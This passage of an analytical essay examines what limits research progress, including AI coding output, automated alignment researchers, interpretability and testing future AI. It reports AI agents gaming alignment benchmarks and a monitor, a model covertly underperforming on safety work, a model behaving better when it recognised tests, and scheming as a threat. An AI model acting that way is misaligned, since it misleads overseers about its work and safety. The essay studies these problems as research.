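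Review changed much more. The company's pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, which implies that roughly nine times as many a month now go without human review. The share that received a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

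Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching few serious errors, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. But reverts are a weak proxy for quality because they don't capture undiscovered security holes, or code that works today but will be hard to modify in three years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

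This case shows why a backlog is an unreliable sign of a shortage of validation. The company kept unmerged work from piling up mostly by merging more of it without human review. Developers elsewhere do something similar. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects close most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to differences in who uses AI than to how people treat AI's work.

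### Review, demand or something else

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to human bottlenecks. Their estimate of σ can't confirm this, because they derive it from that gap. Anything else that held back releases would also produce a low σ.

Some of the gap probably comes from how output is measured. Lines of code rose far more than the number of files changed, perhaps because AI writes more code for the same job. A team that issues a release every month may now put twice as much into each one, which a count of releases would not show. Review also does not easily explain why projects rose much less than pull requests. Developers mostly did more work on the projects they already had. Starting a new project requires someone with a reason to start it, which agents don't provide.

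Weak demand is a better explanation for the marketplace results. People have limited time for apps, and a developer who expects no users has little reason to finish one. But new apps also take time to find an audience, and many may be bad. Demirer and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and their data leave out the software that companies write for their own use.

A useful test would be to look at developers who work alone and need nobody's approval. If review is the main bottleneck, their releases should have risen almost as much as their code. If the gap between code and releases is just as large for them as for other developers, the cause is more likely to be demand, the units used to measure code and releases, or the effort of deciding what to build.

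Whatever the cause, a shortage of programmers was not the main limit on how much software reached users. The evidence is mixed on whether ability limits how much people gain from AI. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of about 160,000 programmers, in which the less experienced used AI most but the productivity gains went to the experienced. That would make sense if using AI well takes judgement. But the data stop at the end of 2024, before agents spread, and He and colleagues found broadly similar gains among junior and senior engineers.

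### Inside an AI laboratory

AI researchers need computing power to test most of their ideas, because they have to train or run a model to see whether a new method works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work in the company's research organisation for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time.

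In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI found that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied greatly by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those in writing the code that serves models to users.

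It's harder to tell how much faster the research itself is going. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, and more experiments don't necessarily produce more discoveries. Agents still do very little of the high-level planning, and people choose which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

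On 7 August of that year, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI tracked fell by 59.2 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of what was freed up. Researchers had other experiments ready within days, as one would expect if they were short of capacity to run tests rather than things to try. However, nobody knows how valuable those experiments were, and a laboratory that pays for its chips anyway will run mediocre experiments rather than leave the chips idle.

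### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

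The timing of the change doesn't fit well with cheap research labour as its cause. At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly, so agents probably contributed little to the first models after the change. They could have contributed much more to later models.

Another possible explanation is that the gains came from older research that was applied late. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 in similar terms. The philosopher Toby Ord worries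 that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

Pretraining loss also measures only part of a model's ability. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Lorica points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

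The broader capability indices don't show the break that appears in the loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing a longer answer. The indices sped up earlier, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found this acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

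That earlier change came at different times in different laboratories. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. People credit coding agents for the second increase, but nobody credited them for the first, when agents were still weak. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. AI has clearly improved faster since 2024, but these data don't show how much of the improvement came from cheap research labour.

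### Can research labour replace computing power?

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, less computing than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require computing power. Much of a laboratory's computing power is therefore used to validate ideas.

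How far extra labour can make up for limited computing power depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table applies the earlier formula to research, giving both inputs equal weight and holding computing power constant.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research output with 10 times the labour | Research output with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
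| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

The best-known estimates come from a 2025 paper by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how the mix of researchers and computing power changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. If laboratories readily shift towards the cheaper input, σ is high.

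The first model counts all research computing alike and gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and computing power of 2.58, so labour can replace much of the computing power. The second model assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest current AI models, and gives a σ of about −0.1. An elasticity can't be negative in theory, so this is effectively zero, which means extra labour alone would achieve nothing. The two estimates differ so much because the largest AI models grew along with the laboratories' computing power. Each researcher had far more computing power but could run few additional experiments at full size.

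Neither estimate deserves much confidence, since both use data from only four companies and from a period when people did nearly all the research. Their disagreement is still useful because it depends on predictive validity, here meaning whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they do, a laboratory can use abundant labour to design and run thousands of small experiments, each needing little compute. If many methods work only in small models, each idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of compute, and additional researchers will mostly wait for chips.

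Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, show how much researchers can learn at small scale. They trained models using combinations of the public datasets and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods 3.7 times. Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so it's uncertain whether the same split holds for the largest models, which use around 10<sup>26</sup>. If it does, much of the progress came from collecting and filtering text, which probably depends less on rare insight than inventing a new design does.

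Economists usually find that σ is below 1 for labour and capital in ordinary industries. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that such figures are a poor guide to AI research, partly because able researchers could redesign their experiments to need less computing power. If so, ability would replace some validation, as good judgement about which molecules to test does in drug development. But AI agents run on the same kind of chips as experiments, so a laboratory that can't buy more chips has to take computing power from its experiments to run more agents.

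### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics shows what AI can do when validation takes almost no effort. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker verifies every logical step. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. This problem about the difficulty of algebraic calculations had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous claim about paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, and it also passed Lean's checks.

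Mathematicians had not found proofs for these problems, but they already had a way to check one. Once AI supplied the proofs, nobody had to wait for a laboratory or a trial to confirm them. The Soviet mathematicians who moved to America probably had to compete for scarce posts and journal pages, but a proof checker isn't limited by either. We can't tell from the new results whether mathematics had been short of labour or of ability, because an AI system can try far more approaches than a person and may also choose better ones.

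### Why AI speeds up some fields first

The AI researcher Jason Wei claims in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Rule* that the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how easy the solution is to verify. He considers verification easy when people agree on what counts as a good solution, checks are fast and can run in huge numbers, scores closely track quality, and a solution can be partly right. Reinforcement learning needs these conditions because it learns from the scores of many attempts.

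Mathematics and much of programming meet most of them. But "proportional" is too precise, and difficulty also matters. Engineers can measure whether code for serving models is fast and gives the right answers, yet OpenAI's agents failed at most such tasks. What developers choose to train for matters too. On the one measure that showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's analysis, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setting.

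If Wei is even roughly right, the spread of AI is a biased test of what limits research fields. AI becomes highly capable first in fields where results are easy to check, and those fields are unlikely to have been limited by validation. Its early successes will therefore tend to come from fields short of labour or ability, which could give the false impression that most fields are short of them. AI-designed drugs fit this pattern, since they have done better in early safety trials, where the proxies are good, than in trials of whether they work.

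The bias also makes AI's failures harder to interpret. If AI does little for a field with slow or unreliable tests, greater ability may not help there, or developers may not have found a way to train AI for that kind of work. Telling which is true would require an AI system shown to be good at choosing ideas in a field where decisive tests are scarce, but showing this would take many of those same tests.

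## Aligning today's AI models: fast feedback and cheap experiments

Much alignment research on current models is more like programming than drug development. A researcher can train a small model to stop flattering its users, score it on a public benchmark and try another method the same afternoon. Anthropic has twice given this kind of work to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments with little human help. The agents added a lot of cheap research labour while the tests stayed much the same, so the results show fairly directly what had been limiting this part of the field.

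### Training a strong model from a weak one's answers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem, weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To imitate this, researchers train a strong model (the student) using only the answers of a weaker model (the teacher) and see how far the student can surpass the teacher. Here the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

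The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a model's accuracy on test questions kept out of training, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on the correct answers instead of the teacher's answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that reaches 70 percent has a PGR of 0.5.

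Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. The agents' combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including the computing power for training.

These scores exaggerate how much better the agents were at research. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and they only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test.

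Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student pick the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding questions, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others changed a single prediction, resubmitted the set, and worked out the correct answer from whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game, but predicted none of these tricks.

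Each agent had started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human-tuned methods. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning and coding severely limited the agents' progress.

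The best method also worked on two tasks that the agents had not optimised for, with a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in maths but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. The gain was half a point, which could easily be noise.

They think the method didn't help on the production data because the strong model's preferences were too weak. The method uses that model's own preferences between two replies to correct the teacher's mistakes. They tried only one method, with a simple way of measuring the preferences, so other methods might still transfer. But anyone who had judged this one by its score on small models would have expected it to do far better.

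### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure. For each, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

Four AI agents surveyed the published methods for fixing a failure. Five more agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to fix it, working in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. An AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

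Three to five benchmarks counted towards the score for each failure. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They combined these shares, c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>n</sub>, with a geometric mean:

score = (c<sub>1</sub> × c<sub>2</sub> × … × c<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third has an ordinary average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40 percent. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its score is zero, so an agent had to improve results on every benchmark.

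The table gives the best valid score for each failure, as Chen and colleagues report it.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
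| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

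Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark per failure from the agents, and the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on all ten of these. The gains held when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

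The claim that the fixes preserved the models' general capabilities is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly lowered the score on general knowledge, school maths or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to count as clear. Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but is unlikely to explain all ten.

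### Agents and experienced researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas.

The agents' best method overtook the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved safety and passed the capability check. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chip, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. If all five agents ran throughout those 6.4 hours, they cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours.

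But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, so they couldn't fix what went wrong. The agents made roughly 150 attempts at each failure and learned from each one. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also say that the best alignment researchers, with more time and resources, might have done better than the 28 they recruited.

Picking the best of 150 scores also favours lucky ones. The benchmarks average about 200 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the top scorer on one such benchmark would look about nine points better than it was. Luck on that scale can't explain the deception result, but it could matter for the sycophancy result. The hidden benchmark is a useful check because the agents couldn't select methods by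 their scores on it.

Comparing the human ideas with each agent's first attempt would be more informative about ability. The studies do include one useful test of ability. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and told the agents to try it faithfully, then improve or abandon it. In another 30 runs, they let the agents choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

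The agents still drew on human ideas, mostly adapting and combining what able people had already published. Both groups had read the same survey of human research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though they tried this only once.

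Requiring more original methods had mixed results. In two extra runs, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough. The winning methods were more novel than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the benchmarks as before. In separate audits, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

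### A shortage of researchers' time

Feedback here was fast. If five agents worked for the full 48 hours and made 150 attempts, each attempt took about an hour and a half on average, including reading, coding, 30 minutes of training and scoring. The trial in localised prostate cancer took 18 years to produce one result.

Both research teams describe human time as the bottleneck in this kind of work. Wen and colleagues wrote that they had far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Researchers often say this, but here the supply of labour did increase, and results improved. If tests had been scarce, the extra methods would have had to wait to be tested. If the field had lacked good ideas, the human suggestions in the August study should have given some agents an advantage.

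In the toy field, even a perfect judge of ideas adds nothing once researchers can test all 200 ideas. This can also explain why expert guidance made so little difference in August. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work. That is plausible when an attempt costs a few dollars, but much less so when it requires a clinical trial.

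Both teams chose these problems because they were easy to score, so the results can't show what limits alignment research as a whole. The scores were also meaningful only because of human work, such as when Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each candidate benchmark before accepting it. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise for without gaming them.

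AI agents that do research also have to be honest to be useful. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none produced a method they reported. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could tamper with the scoring or hide unfavourable results. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

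### Whether better scores mean better behaviour

Fast tests help only if they have predictive validity, meaning that methods that raise benchmark scores also improve how models behave in use. Developers can eventually check this for today's models by releasing a model, seeing how it behaves with millions of people, and correcting it. This is much closer to a decisive test than anything available for systems whose failures would be irreversible, though the results may not carry over to those systems. Learning this way is also slow and sometimes harmful, so developers would like benchmarks to reveal problems before release.

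The August study offers some encouragement. Chen and colleagues tested the methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a situation, converses with the model under test, and grades that model's worst behaviour. The winning methods reduced bad behaviour in these audits for almost every failure, and audit results generally improved as benchmark scores rose. However, the improvement didn't generalise when agents optimised only one benchmark, so several different proxies were more useful than one.

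Petri is also a proxy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so a blind spot in that model would affect every audit. Some of the hidden benchmarks also closely resembled the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used different games from the same collection as the visible one.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which a model worked on a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is much better than the half-point gain in April. But Sonnet 5 had optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer an independent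 check. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

An experiment at Anthropic shows why an independent check matters. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models in several ways and measured their misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits. Training a model on a quite different task, advising people about their own ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents describing how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

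Several kinds of training therefore improved the score, and no one could have told from the score alone which of them had taught the model something general. This is a serious problem for automated research, because an agent rewarded for the score has a strong incentive to train on cases that resemble the benchmark's. In ten of the 39 cheating attempts in August, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get the data past the monitor.

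Anthropic's broader experience is not much more encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works with these models daily and has seen many results that outsiders haven't, but this is a general judgement. It doesn't include a figure for any benchmark's predictive validity, and nobody seems to have one.

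Tests of "unlearning" are a more concrete example of a misleading score. Developers use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and they usually check it by asking questions the model should no longer be able to answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model can pass this check and still contain the knowledge.

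### Instruments that look inside a model

Shone and Dunlap could see this because they examined the model's neurons, the small units that make up its network, as well as its answers. Their work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text. Interpretability is a new instrument for alignment, so how much the field gains from it is evidence of how much validation was holding the field back.

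The clearest case so far involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a Google DeepMind team, reports that the model scored zero percent for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. It had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found the pattern of internal activity that accompanied this recognition and subtracted it while the model worked, and the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. This only partly corrected for the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any such awareness may have been higher.

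More alignment researchers, or cleverer ones, would have made little difference if they had kept relying on the result of zero failures, because they would have seen nothing to fix. Even in today's models, this kind of hidden misbehaviour is a validation problem, although the benchmarks give fast feedback.

A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of the model together. The first turns a list of numbers representing internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for recovering them accurately, so the description has to carry information about that activity.

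Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, and a fluent one can be wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main examples with other methods.

Simpler instruments can also help. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons, which need no extra training, usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons also help auditors find behaviours that someone has hidden in a model by retraining it.

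These results have changed what researchers work on. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and Lindsey reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has proved easier. Anthropic already monitors deployed models using such tools, but the team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

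They are becoming more necessary because an older source of evidence is getting worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A developer who relied on written reasoning could see fewer warning signs in a newer model even if the model behaved no better.

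Researchers can quickly test an interpretability tool by training a model to misbehave in a known way and asking an auditor to find the flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with AI agents as auditors, and agents that had their tool outperformed those that didn't, sometimes without access to the data that had caused the flaw. But people chose and planted those flaws, and a tool that finds them may still miss one that arises on its own in ordinary training.

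## Aligning future AI systems: the decisive test cannot be run in advance

Developers of today's models can test a fix within hours and can correct or withdraw a released model that misbehaves. They could not count on doing either with future systems, meaning AI systems capable enough that nobody could reverse a serious alignment failure. The decisive test of an alignment method for such a system is to give the system real power and see whether it does what its developers intend, but by then people are already relying on the method.

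### Why nobody can run the test

The decisive test of an alignment method for future AI systems can't start yet, because those systems don't exist. The 18-year prostate cancer trial was slow, but researchers had patients to enrol on the first day.

Building a future system would remove this obstacle but introduce a worse one, because the damage from a failed test may be irreversible. When a drug trial goes badly, doctors stop it and design the next one differently. If an AI system took control of the infrastructure people depend on, they might not be able to run another trial.

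Developers could instead test the system where it can't do serious harm, but good behavior there would do little to show that it is aligned. A system with goals of its own might also behave well in order to gain power later, which researchers call scheming. A mild version of this problem has already appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested.

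Rare failures are hard to rule out even in a system that isn't scheming. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, the system could still fail about three times per million uses. If people used it a billion times a day, that would be about 3,000 failures a day, assuming the tests resemble real use.

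### Where trial and error breaks down

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that if this process works for alignment, people will probably find the problems in time and survive. Most worlds in which AI kills everyone are therefore ones where the process fails, and he thinks anyone trying to reduce that risk should concentrate on those worlds.

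Trial and error could fail because capabilities jump suddenly, so that the first very capable system has to be right without earlier attempts to learn from, or because a system deceives its testers. Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are at least as likely. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, and customers are no better off. He expects the same problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens whatever they rated highly. This fixes some mistakes but also favours mistakes that the raters don't notice.

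People may also fail to ask the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and publishes the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of widespread use.

Asking an AI what to look for helps only if people can check the answer. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making a strange powder. If one adviser says the powder will explode and another says it lets people see distant places, the lord can't tell who is right without knowing far more chemistry. He could mix the powder himself to find out, but that would be dangerous.

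None of these examples needs a superhuman system. The dashboard is a proxy that stops being predictive once people optimise it, and feedback on leaded petrol took decades to arrive. But Wentworth's argument identifies where the danger would be without establishing how large it is. His advice to concentrate on the worlds where trial and error fails also assumes that researchers can do useful work on them. If nobody can tell whether a project helps in those worlds, researchers might achieve more by making the other worlds a little safer.

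Developers can also give trial and error more chances to work by increasing capabilities in small steps and studying each new system in confinement before building the next.

### Theory extrapolates too

Theoretical research has the same problem. A proof about all possible agents applies to a future system only if that system satisfies the proof's assumptions, and theorists can base those assumptions only on experience of a world without such systems. Researchers can't test whether the system satisfies them until it exists.

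Under every technical plan, researchers therefore develop a solution on proxies and rely on it carrying over to future AI systems. Both theory and experiment require this extrapolation. Experimenters extrapolate from weaker models, interpretability researchers from tools that worked on weaker models, and theorists from idealised agents.

Plans still differ greatly in how far a method must generalize beyond the systems it was tested on. Researchers can make a method more likely to work on more capable systems by learning why it works. They can also make each new system only slightly more capable than the last, so that the method has to generalize less at each step. Smaller steps take time, and a developer that fears its competitors has little time to spare. The shortage of validation is therefore partly institutional, and an agreement to slow down could ease it without any scientific advance.

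### Adding up evidence about a system nobody can test

Many developers hope that AI agents will do most of the alignment research on their successors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines what could go wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. In the paper's sketch of the plan, Agent N and human researchers study the more capable Agent N+1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

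Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp research tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though some are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suspect that alignment has many of these dangerous tasks, including deciding what a result on a proxy implies about a system's alignment and combining many such results into one probability.

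Training agents on human approval makes this worse because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test infer the test's purpose. Some current errors are easy to catch, such as Claude Opus 4.7's attempts to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as the work becomes harder to check.

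Science has usually survived poor judgement because later experiments exposed it. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon it. In alignment, an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the mistake.

Correlated evidence can mislead even if every individual result is sound. Suppose five tests each miss a misaligned system 20 percent of the time. The chance that all five miss it is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 0.00032, if their errors are independent, but 0.2 if the errors are fully correlated, because the last four tests then add no information. The middle row of the table assumes that 5 percent of misaligned systems can fool every test, perhaps by recognising when they are being tested, and that errors on the other 95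 percent are independent. The last column assumes that 10 percent of systems are misaligned before testing and that aligned systems always pass.

| Relation between the tests' errors | Chance that all five miss a misaligned system | Share of systems passing all five that are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00032 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 5 percent of misaligned systems fool every test | 0.05 | 1 in 180 |
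| Fully correlated | 0.2 | 1 in 46 |

Each individual test is equally good in all three rows. A small shared blind spot makes the overall result about 150 times worse than if the tests were independent, and adding five more tests with the same blind spot would hardly improve it.

Alignment research has several likely sources of shared blind spots. AI agents may have the same weights and training data, human reviewers have similar biases, and papers often rest on the same assumptions. Ten papers might each give evidence that a system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their personalities. The correlations between errors can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't fails at the same time.

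Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to supervise and hope that the skill carries over, but checking whether it has requires the judgement that people lack. Or they could use scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into parts that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Existing methods have no good way to recombine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated. The paper argues that these errors are a problem but doesn't estimate how large they would be. Human researchers also make correlated mistakes, though they can't make as many as AI agents can.

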